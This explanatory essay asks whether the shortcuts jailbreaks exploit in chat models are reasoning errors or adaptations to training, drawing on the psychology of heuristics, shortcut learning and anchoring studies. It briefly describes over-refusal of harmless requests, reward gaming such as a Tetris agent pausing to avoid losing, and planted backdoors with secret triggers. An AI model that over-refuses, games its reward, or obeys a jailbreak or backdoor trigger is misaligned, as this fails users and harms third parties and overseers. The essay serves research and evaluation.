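# Are the shortcuts that jailbreaks exploit errors or adaptations to how language models are trained?

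## Heuristics, ecological rationality and how chat models are trained

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a great deal of it. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained further to answer people. Developers also train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model comply anyway. Many jailbreaks exploit dispositions that serve a model well in ordinary use, such as taking a user's word, following instructions, and continuing a pattern set by examples. When one of these dispositions lets an attack succeed, it could be an error in the model's reasoning, or an adaptation to the model's training that fails because the attacker has created a situation it doesn't fit.

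The same puzzle comes up without any attack. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked several chat models whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) lists the models as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four told him to walk, even though he needed to have the car there to wash it.

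Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated what drives this answer. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each of seven models with public weights favoured walking. They then repeated the test with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance is sensible. In every model the two curves had nearly the same shape (correlations ran from 0.80 to 0.97). The need to bring the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In six of the seven models this shift was too small to change the answer at short distances, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the models behave as if they had a rule, "if it's near, walk", which works for the coffee shop, and made only a modest correction when the car was needed. Newer models still often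 get this type of question wrong. When Li and colleagues asked ten models, in versions from July 2026, about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) classes the mistake as "salience bias", meaning that the number in the question outweighs a requirement the question leaves unstated. The word "bias" suggests faulty reasoning, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether such shortcuts in people should be judged that way.

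### The dispute about human shortcuts

A heuristic, or shortcut, is a simple rule or disposition that uses only part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, made heuristics famous mainly for their failures, although they granted that such rules are "quite useful". For example, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, and in any given scene the farther objects do look less sharp. But on a hazy day the same rule makes everything seem farther away than it is. They looked for mistakes of this kind in judgements of probability, using the laws of probability as the standard. In this tradition, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of correct judgement.

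Their taxi-cab problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry reproduces, shows the method. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a cab hits someone at night, and a witness says it was Blue. Tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue? Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. That makes 29 reports of "Blue", of which 12 are right, so the probability is 12/29, or about 41%. The most common answer was 80%. People went by the witness's reliability and ignored the base rate, which is how common each kind of case is overall.

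In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the groups by a factor of 5.44, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, both groups put the chance that it described an engineer at 50%.

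The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues criticized these results on several grounds, including the wording of the questions and the design of the experiments. In the best-known case, subjects read about Linda, whose description suggests a feminist, and most of them judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That is a mistake if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But when a later experimenter asked which was more frequent instead, the share of subjects making the mistake fell from 77% to 27%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In another study, the experimenters told subjects that sketches of engineers and lawyers were a random sample, when the sketches were actually invented. Gigerenzer, who acknowledges that he is a party to the dispute, recalls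 in *The rationality wars* (2024) that when his group let people draw the sketches from a real urn, the neglect of base rates largely disappeared. These changes made the errors much less common but didn't eliminate them.

The deeper disagreement is about the standard for judging reasoning. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that the dispute was mostly about words, and they stood by their norms. Gigerenzer thinks the dispute is about what good reasoning is. By his standard, ecological rationality, a strategy is rational to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where it is used. The idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since you have to look at both to see why they cut. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that no heuristic is good or bad in itself and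 that one can only ask in which environments it does well.

Both schools would mark "walk" as the wrong answer to the car wash question, but they would disagree about the rule behind it. A follower of Tversky and Kahneman would call the rule a source of systematic error. A follower of Gigerenzer would first want to know how often, in the questions people actually ask chat models, a short distance is a good reason to walk.

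### A simple rule that beats a fuller one

The ecological school makes the surprising claim that ignoring information can make judgements more accurate, even when the information takes no effort to obtain. This goes beyond the generally accepted point that a rough rule can save effort but lose some accuracy.

The standard example is take-the-best, a rule from *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996). It can be used to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants from yes-or-no facts (cues) about each, such as whether it is the capital or has a team in the top football league. Each cue has a validity, which is the proportion of the inferences it allows that are correct. Take-the-best checks the cues in order, starting with the most valid. At the first cue on which the cities differ, it picks the city with the "yes" and stops. So if neither city is the capital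 and only one has a top-league team, the rule picks that city and ignores any later cues.

Gigerenzer's group tested take-the-best against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights all the cues to fit the data as closely as possible. They used 20 data sets, on topics from school dropout rates to road accidents. Collins gives the average results in a review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, the book in which the group reported the test. On the data used to fit them, regression made the correct choice 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was correct 71% of the time and regression 68%. Take-the-best also used fewer cues, averaging 2.4 per decision compared with 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had predicted that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

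Take-the-best's lead over regression is small and depends on how the two are compared. When regression could use the underlying numbers instead of yes-or-no cues, the two tied at 76%. Bayesian networks, a still more complex method, beat take-the-best by three points. Most of the data sets were also small, and only two had more than 100 examples. The result is still striking, because on the ordinary view a rule that ignores most of its evidence shouldn't be competitive.

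A formula from statistics accounts for it:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If we train the same method many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same source, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how widely its predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the randomness in the thing predicted, which no method can remove. The formula, expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise, follows from splitting each error into those parts, squaring the sum and averaging over samples. The cross terms drop out because the scatter and the noise each average to zero and are independent of each other. A method with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 5 plus noise, which is lower than the 9 plus noise of an unbiased method with a variance of 9.

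Gigerenzer and Brighton use temperatures to show that a biased model can predict better than an unbiased one. They invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, and fitted polynomials of different degrees to samples of 30 noisy readings. A quadratic is biased because it can't match a cubic, while a degree-10 polynomial can match it and has no bias. The quadratic still predicted better, because the degree-10 curve varied so much from one sample to the next.

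This argument has limits. The formula applies directly to squared error. When an answer is either right or wrong, as in the city contest, bias and variance combine differently, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a generalisation that covers such cases. Variance also matters most when observations are scarce, and language models are usually trained on plenty of text. Low bias doesn't guarantee the best performance either, since Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best has no bias but still performs worse than a version of itself that uses more information. Finally, none of the 20 data sets included an opponent who chose the cues to mislead.

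Critics also argue that take-the-best seems to need little computation only because someone has already worked out which cues are valid and put them in order. The count of 2.4 cues leaves out this earlier work, which in a language model happens during training.

### What each stage of training rewards

A model's training ecology consists of the texts, tasks, feedback and rewards that shaped it, and how often each kind occurred. It corresponds to the natural and social environment of Gigerenzer's human subjects. The details of training differ between developers, but the main stages are similar.

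Training starts with text prediction, the stage that uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage cut off at some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, so the penalty is largest when the model confidently predicted a different token. This stage rewards writing what the author of the passage would have written, and it favors true statements only to the extent that authors tend to write them. It also rewards using any pattern in the passage that helps with prediction. For example, after nine questions with one-word answers, the tenth answer will probably be one word long, and a model that picks this up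 gets a lower penalty. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

Before instruction tuning, a model may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer, because its training text includes lists of questions. To correct this, developers collect requests paired with good responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict the responses. This training rewards the model for treating the user's message as a task and carrying it out as the demonstrations do. If the demonstrations mostly accept what users say about themselves and their purposes, the model learns to accept it too.

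Next, developers train the model on human preferences. Raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Under this formula, raters prefer A half the time if the scores are equal, and about 88% of the time if A scores 2 points higher. Developers then reward the chat model for high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This training rewards what raters like about a response when they read it, which overlaps a lot with what is accurate and useful, but less so when raters have no way to check.

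Preference training is often a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. On these tasks, the model is rewarded for passing the check, whatever method it used.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is defined more by this aim than by a separate stage of training, and developers use the methods above: demonstrations of declining, raters who prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and automatic scores for both. They can also include harmless requests that look suspicious and reward the model for helping with them. The model receives only text and has no access to anyone's intentions, so refusal training rewards it for sorting requests by their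 wording and context.

Each stage of training rewards some dispositions that could turn into shortcuts. Calling one of these dispositions an adaptation also requires evidence that training produced or kept it because it was rewarded.

### Jailbreaks, refusals and how researchers count them

Refusal training can fail in two ways. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives help it was trained to refuse. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program and lecture the user about violence instead.

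The usual measure of the first failure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden help. The rate depends on which requests the researchers chose and how many tries they count as one attempt. If a single try works 1% of the time and tries are independent, then 100 tries work at least once about 63% of the time. The rate also depends on the judge, which is often another language model and can make mistakes. In their work on car washes and similar scenarios, Li and colleagues told a model judge about the hidden requirement in each scenario, then had it grade altered versions from which they had removed the requirement. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

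The same experiments show why a low attack success rate means little on its own. A model that always answers "drive" will get the car-wash question right, but it will give the wrong answer to someone who only wants to walk over and buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore tested models on pairs of scenarios, one with the hidden requirement and one without. Where the requirement was absent, the ten models still chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on scenarios with the requirement, getting essentially all of them right, but fell to fourth when both scenarios in each pair were counted. Similarly, a model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate should be reported with an over-refusal rate, measured on harmless requests that look like the harmful ones.

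## When a shortcut counts as an error, an adaptation, a by-product or a mismatch

An attack success rate counts outputs as errors when they go against the developer's wishes, but an output that is wrong by one standard can be right by another. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland. But if its task is to predict what people will write next, "Warsaw" is still right, because most people would still write it.

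Something is an error only if it fails to meet a standard. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that it is an error when a neuron in the visual cortex fires with no edge in view, because evolution selected such neurons for detecting edges. Smoke without fire is not an error in this sense, even though smoke is a sign of fire.

Four standards matter for a chat model. The first is the training objective, meaning the scores that shaped the model's weights, such as the penalty for a badly predicted token or the reward model's rating. The second is the developer's intention, which those scores only approximate. The third is what the user wants to get done. The fourth is the interests of third parties, who take no part in the conversation but can suffer from what comes out of it.

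A successful jailbreak meets the user's aim but not the developer's, and it puts third parties at risk if the help is really dangerous. Whether it succeeds by the training objective is harder to say, because training used several different scores and perhaps never applied them to a prompt much like the attack. The forbidden answer might be a likely continuation of the text, and so score well as a prediction, but a grader who saw it during refusal training would have marked it down. A jailbreak is therefore less clearly a success by the training objective than "Warsaw" is. A model that over-refuses, for example by not explaining how to kill a frozen program, harms no third party, but it fails the user and the developer, even if an automatic grader that reacted to the word "kill" had rewarded similar refusals.

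Williams thinks that a model's training history can settle which task the model is performing. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour. By that test, "Warsaw" would be a success for a model trained only on prediction, and plausibly a failure for one whose raters preferred true answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly compares training to evolution, with a set of weights getting its function from its role in reducing the training penalty. This is a reasonable way to decide what a model's dispositions are for, but other standards still apply, since a person harmed by an answer has no reason to care what the raters preferred.

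### Adaptations make mistakes too

We call an output an error when we judge it to be wrong. Calling the disposition behind it an adaptation is a claim that training produced or kept that disposition because it improved performance in the training environment.

Performance here means the score in training, so an adaptation need not be useful. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead learned to pause the game so as not to lose. Pausing was an adaptation to the reward, but useless for playing Tetris. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues call this proxy failure in *The roots of rationality*, a survey of how minds and populations adapt. A process that optimises an imperfect stand-in for a goal can drift away from the goal.

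Even a desirable adaptation will produce errors, because training rewards what works on average. The take-the-best heuristic often chose wrongly on new data, though it did better than regression. A jailbreak can therefore exploit an adaptation and still produce an error. For example, a model may have learned to trust users for good reason and still be wrong to trust the user attempting the jailbreak.

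A by-product is a disposition that arose by accident or alongside something useful, and that training did not favour for its own effects. It may turn out to be useful, but its usefulness doesn't explain why the model has it.

A mismatch is a disposition that worked where the model learned it and fails where people now use it. The term doesn't specify how the disposition arose, though people usually suspect an adaptation. Mismatches are easy to find if any environment counts. Bhui and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that every assumption an algorithm relies on is misleading in some environment. Calling a disposition a mismatch is therefore interesting only if the model actually meets the environment where it fails, as public chat models do when attackers use them.

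It can also be unclear whether a disposition ever worked. Bhui and colleagues describe learning environments as "wicked" when the feedback is incomplete, delayed or irrelevant. Feedback on a chat model's answers is often incomplete because a grader who reads an answer doesn't find out what a user would do with it. A tendency to believe users could therefore score well throughout training even if the model was never good at telling who was honest. Its later failure under attack would be a mismatch when judged by the training objective, but when judged by the interests of third parties, the tendency may have been faulty all along without anyone having checked.

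### Useful traits that nothing selected

The usefulness of a disposition doesn't show that training selected it for that use. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused colleagues of a similar mistake in their own field, dividing an organism into separate traits and making up an adaptive story for each. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where domes rest on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space below the dome, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. These spaces are an unavoidable result of setting a dome on round arches, and artists later decorated them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect put the spaces there to hold them.

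Queller (1995) parodied the paper in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, subtitled "a critique of a rhetorical programme". Even if that criticism is fair, the distinction between what a trait does now and why it exists is sound and applies directly to trained models.

In machine learning, a trait can also arise by chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β = 0.4 and *D* = 5 days, and also if β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 days.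 Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but they imply different epidemics later. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early cases, equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the arbitrary starting point of the fitting determined which peak the model predicted.

They found the same thing in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained five copies of it, then trained each copy 20 separate times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, changing only the random seeds. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% of the pronouns right. They then tested the models on sentences where "he" or "she" might refer to someone named by profession, and measured how closely each model's leanings followed the real share of women in each job. The correlation was 0.26 in some models and as high as 0.51 in others. A model's accuracy barely predicted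 how strongly it leaned (the rank correlation was 0.08). The pressure for accuracy can't explain why some models relied on gender so heavily, since others relied on it much less and scored about the same.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast such cases with what they call structural failures. One image classifier for skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, so they carried real information, and the most accurate possible model for those photographs would have used them. Relying on the ink was therefore an adaptation, but it is also a mismatch in a clinic where no doctor has looked at the skin yet.

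Examining a single trained model may not show which kind of failure it has. Retraining with new seeds helps, because if a shortcut's strength varies while accuracy stays the same, the variation is due to chance. A shortcut that appears in every run is harder to classify, because it can result from the network's architecture even when the training data would have rewarded another rule just as well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels, or position. It used position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. A convolutional network, whose design makes it largely ignore position, would not have learned that shortcut from the same pictures.

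Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more narrowly than psychologists use "heuristic". For them, a shortcut is a rule that does well on data like the training data but fails in more demanding conditions, as when a classifier recognises cows by the grass and misses a cow on a beach. Failure is part of this definition, so take-the-best wouldn't qualify. They acknowledge that the failure is relative to what people wanted, and write that which solution is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They give the example of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were solving the rewarded task by smelling the paint.

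The models in these two papers are now outdated. The largest BERT had 340 million parameters, and most of the examples in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* are image classifiers. The results show that a model can perform well even if it has acquired shortcuts by accident, but not how often this happens in today's chat models.

### Four tests

Whether a jailbreak exploits an adaptation comes down to four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

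1. Did training favour the shortcut? The best evidence is a change in the data or the rewards that makes the disposition stronger or weaker as predicted.
2. Does it help in ordinary use? This concerns the requests people make now, which may differ from those in training.
3. Does the attack work through that same shortcut? A model may have a useful tendency to trust users and still fall to an attack that has nothing to do with trust. Weakening the shortcut should make the attack fail more often.
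4. Does removing it cost ordinary performance? Researchers found such a cost in some image classifiers, but it has to be measured case by case.

A shortcut that helps a model in ordinary use may still be removable without hurting its performance. Grass is a helpful clue that a picture shows a cow, but a classifier that learned to recognise the animal's shape might do just as well without it. If removing a shortcut would do harm, that still doesn't prove training favoured it. Filling in the spandrels would ruin the mosaics, even though the spandrels are a by-product of the arches.

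Three awkward cases show how the answers can come apart.

| Case | Favoured by training or evolution? | Helps in ordinary use? | Does the trick work through it? | Costly to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog snapping at a pellet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted backdoor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Heavy reliance on gender in pronoun models | No | No measurable gain | Yes | Apparently not |

Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, so an experimenter can get a frog to snap at a pellet. Williams, again following Shea, counts this snap as an error. Frogs kept the disposition because such things were mostly flies, or at least food, so a snap that catches a pellet has failed. Williams therefore rejects the view that the frog has succeeded because it is built to catch small dark flying things and has caught one. The snap is an error produced by an adaptation, in a laboratory that the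 frog's ancestors never faced.

The comparison with the frog only partly fits language models. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry, and one that did so often enough would do worse than its rivals, which is why the snap counts as an error. Text prediction doesn't penalize a model for repeating a popular falsehood, so the same argument doesn't show that a false sentence is an error for a model trained only to predict text. The argument applies better to later training, provided that the raters or automatic checks could tell when an answer was bad.

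A backdoor is a response that someone plants by tampering with a model's training data. The model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, and then it does what the saboteur wanted. Training rewarded this response, so by the definition above it is an adaptation to an ecology that included the doctored examples. It isn't a mismatch, because it does the same thing in use as it did in training. Yet it does nothing for ordinary users, and a developer who could remove it without affecting anything else would lose nothing that anyone but the saboteur wanted. This is a problem for the view that calling a disposition an "adaptation" defends it. The ecological school defends heuristics by their success in use, and a backdoor has no such success.

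The pronoun models are the reverse. Their heavier reliance on gender was an accident of the random seed and brought no measurable gain in accuracy. It is a real weakness, because a sentence about a woman in a mostly male job can mislead them. It could be reduced at least to the level of the least reliant models without a measurable loss of accuracy. It is unclear whether a model with no such reliance would be as accurate, because none of the 100 models was reported to be free of it. Some reliance may therefore have been an adaptation, even though the excess was a by-product. The four questions are therefore best asked about how strongly a model relies on a cue, as well as whether it does.

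### How to test a claim of adaptation

The question about training is the hardest of the four to answer, because retraining a large model with one ingredient changed is expensive. The equivalent question is even harder for psychologists, who can't rerun anyone's evolution or upbringing. Bhui and colleagues also mention the worry that, without clear constraints, psychologists can explain almost any behaviour as optimal for something.

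*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for limiting this freedom, called ecologically rational analysis. Researchers first specify the environment, then work out the best behaviour for it, and only then compare people's behaviour with that standard.

To build an environment, they asked the language model Claude 2 for pairs of quantities in which one predicts the other, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for plausible values. This gave about 10,000 small problems in which a learner has to work out the relationship. Around 75% of the relationships were linear, mostly with positive slopes, and the researchers compared the relationships with 60 real data sets. They trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, on these problems until its predictions were close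 to the best possible. Then they gave it the tasks that people had done in published experiments.

They did this for 15 experiments on learning relationships, learning categories and choosing between options. Like people, the network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones. Its guesses about the curve behind a scatter plot were also closer to people's than those of a similar network trained on an environment designed by hand. The mean squared difference was 0.017 compared with 0.026, and 0.022 compared with 0.042 when the task went beyond the range of the data. In one category-learning experiment, the network best explained an estimated 43% of participants, only slightly more than the 41% best explained by an older model.

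In the experiments on choosing, the network came to rely mostly on one cue when the training problems listed the cues in order of importance. When the problems instead made every cue point in a known direction, it weighted the cues about equally. When the problems did neither, it used graded weights. People had shown the same three strategies in an earlier study. So a network that started with no heuristics acquired something like take-the-best only in the environment that suited it.

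This is good evidence that adaptation could produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show that it did. The network trained on hand-designed environments used the same three strategies, so this result doesn't depend on how realistic the generated problems were. For the choice problems, the researchers had no real-world baseline and compared the generated sets with one another instead. They acknowledge that a scientist still has to decide which features of the environment matter, and that their method largely ignores limits on attention and memory.

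Researchers can control how artificial networks are trained. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of artificial task, one of which was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing several draws. A network can do this by memorising the urns used in training and working out which one it has been given. Or it can ignore those urns and estimate the mixture from the draws alone, as if any mixture were possible. Suppose training used only two urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After 7 reds in 10 draws, the odds are 256 to 1 that the urn is the mostly red one, so the memorising strategy gives about an 80% chance of another red. The general strategy adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, which gives 8/12, or about 67%. The memorising strategy is more accurate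 than the general one on the two training urns but less accurate on new urns.

The networks memorised when there were few urns and used the general strategy when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they started with the general strategy and switched to memorising as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, without looking at the weights, from a formula that weighs how well each strategy fits the training data against how complex it is. The formula has to include complexity because memorising nearly always gives better scores in training, so a formula based on fit alone would predict memorising throughout. A disposition can therefore be present in a network partly because it is simple, and it is then not a pure adaptation in the sense defined above.

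The same analysis of a chat model's trust in its users would start with the mix of honest and dishonest requests in its training and how graders scored each kind of answer. Only the developer is likely to have those records.

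## The argument that a misled model is reasoning well

If nearly all the text and requests a model learned from were honest, taking its input at face value would be sensible, and a successful deception would seem to be the deceiver's fault. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues along these lines in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, responding to computer scientists who report that language models show the same cognitive biases as people. His replies adapt defences of human reasoning by Gigerenzer and others.

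### Judging a model as if it were a person

Thorstad adopts the philosopher Thomas Kelly's version of the usual definition, under which a bias must depart from a genuine norm. Because the norm must be genuine, one can answer a charge of bias by replying that the experimenters measured their subjects against the wrong norm. Kelly also recognises a use of "bias" that implies no fault, and defends it in *In defense of bias* (2025). Thorstad sets that use aside because the researchers he is answering clearly use the word to mean a fault.

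Thorstad defines a cognitive bias in a language model as anything that would be a cognitive bias in a human. For example, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors, and people later recalled it as containing more women than men. If that is a bias in people, a model that makes the same mistake is biased too. Many philosophers doubt that norms apply to models at all, because models may lack consciousness or control over what they do, and this definition lets Thorstad avoid that dispute.

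Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warns against this kind of standard, because a model may be competent at a task even if it does it in a way no person would. Thorstad answers such worries by arguing that if quite different norms apply to models, finding a human bias in one was never a good reason to call it faulty. That argument works against the researchers he criticises, who were looking for human biases, but it is less help to a developer who wants to know whether a model can be trusted.

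Thorstad's standard is also separate from the training objective, the developer's intention, the user's aim and the interests of third parties. An answer can serve none of these and still come from reasoning that would be faultless in a person with the same information.

### Wrong code placed before a problem

Thorstad's most important example for understanding jailbreaks is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a starting value. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had people spin a wheel and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had first considered the number 10 and 45% among those who had considered 65.

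In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) looked for something similar in two models that write programs, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. They used 164 programming problems, each with a description of what a function should do and a few examples. Before each problem, they placed a function that began like a correct solution and then went wrong, such as by looping over its inputs and printing them. The model then had to complete the real problem, which started with the same correct opening lines. Both models solved fewer problems than they did without the planted function. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, Codex reproduced the planted loop in 32% to 61% of its answers. It often mixed the loop with code of its own, and in 3% to 11% of answers it worked the loop into a correct solution.

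Thorstad objects that this experiment provides no evidence about process. "Anchoring" originally meant that a person starts from the anchor and adjusts too little. For two decades, psychologists who traced people's reasoning found no sign of that process in the early experiments, so he thinks nobody should assume it in a model from its outputs alone. Researchers have since begun to look inside models. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured how numerical anchors changed the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers, and how much each part of the prompt contributed. Anchors mostly pulled the answers towards them, but a stronger pull didn't always go with a larger contribution from the anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) searches for the parts of the network that carry the effect. This work can show where an anchor affects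 an answer, but that doesn't establish that the anchor has more influence than it should.

Thorstad's next objection concerns how much influence the planted code should have. A house's listing price rightly affects what people will pay, because it carries information about the house. The planted code was also relevant, since it shared its opening lines with a correct solution. Using relevant information is a bias only when the information is given too much weight, and Thorstad says that Jones and Steinhardt didn't try to show this.

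He is right that lower accuracy doesn't prove overuse, since anyone who learns from evidence will do worse when it is misleading. Showing overuse would require knowing how often earlier code is a good guide. Suppose that relying on it raises a model's success rate by 10 percentage points when the code is sound and lowers it by 30 points when it isn't. Then relying on it improves the overall success rate only if the code is sound more than 75% of the time. Neither side measured this for Codex. *Unspoken Hints* (2025), a later study of hints in reasoning problems, found that correct hints helped most on difficult problems, while wrong ones lowered accuracy on some mid-level mathematics and logic.

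The appeal to relevance is even stronger against another of Jones and Steinhardt's experiments. They asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to estimate quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, after giving it a true upper or lower bound. Unlike a number from a wheel, a true bound gives information about the quantity being estimated. When the bound was 50% away from the right answer, the estimate moved towards the bound in 43% of cases and away from it in 11%. In another 32%, the output was gibberish.

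But relevance can't explain the results when Jones and Steinhardt planted code unrelated to the problem. They took the description of a different problem, chosen at random, and followed it with a useless line, such as an instruction to do nothing. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and on average it copied the line in 81% of its answers. If Codex copied code according to its relevance, we would expect it to copy less here than from the near-solutions, but it apparently copied more. The comparison is rough, because in the other experiment Codex usually had the start of a correct solution to build on.

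Another of Thorstad's arguments could cover even this case. He says Codex and CodeGen were exposed to natural human errors in training but hardly at all to programmers trying to manipulate them into copying irrelevant code, so a rational agent with that experience would presume that its input was relevant. He compares the models to readers of his own paper, who have no reason to suspect that he lied about the studies in it.

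Jones and Steinhardt give this argument some support. They suggest that on GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied much of the training data, a function that follows an empty one may often be empty too. If so, copying the useless line was a good prediction even though it was a bad answer for the user. In the same way, "Warsaw" could be a good prediction and still be a false statement about Poland. They offer this only as a possibility, and it would take separate evidence to show that training produced the copying in this way.

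Even if the presumption of honesty is justified, it doesn't justify copying, because honest programmers make mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) notes that the data used to train such models often contain a substantial number of faulty snippets. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a smaller version of CodeGen on unfinished programs, after changing an operator in each to introduce a potential bug. The share of completed programs that passed their tests fell by more than half. Such slips are common in everyday programming, so the weakness appears in ordinary use without an adversary. We would expect even a person who trusted a colleague completely to check the colleague's code, and by Thorstad's definition a model that systematically fails to do so has a bias.

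One of Jones and Steinhardt's results involves no misleading input. They asked Codex to write code that would delete every file that used all of the software packages named in the prompt. With one or two packages, it got this right for 90% of prompts. With three or more, at least 80% of prompts produced code that would delete files it should have kept, such as any file that used just one of the packages. The requests were honest and clear, so a presumption of honesty doesn't justify these errors.

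### The base rate in the drug study

Thorstad's argument is stronger when critics hold a model to a doubtful norm. Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, trained BERT to classify how two drugs mentioned in a sentence interact. Four labels covered kinds of interaction, and a fifth, "negative", meant there was none. In the data, 85.2% of the examples were negative. Lin and Ng then gave BERT 100 test sentences with the medical terms replaced by "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model could only guess at random on such sentences and so should choose each label 20% of the time, and they scored bias as the distance from 20%. After training on the full data set, BERT's score for "negative" was 52, which means it chose that label about 72% of the time.

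Thorstad replies that the model had correctly learned that most of the drug pairs don't interact, and that it should rely on this when it has no other evidence. Lin and Ng were faulting a model for using a base rate, whereas Tversky and Kahneman, in the taxi-cab problem, faulted people for ignoring one. The 20% norm also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If someone merged the four kinds of interaction into one label, the "unbiased" share of negative answers would rise to 50%, although nothing about the drugs had changed. Thorstad adds that since 72% is less than 85.2%, the model relied on the base rate too little, if anything.

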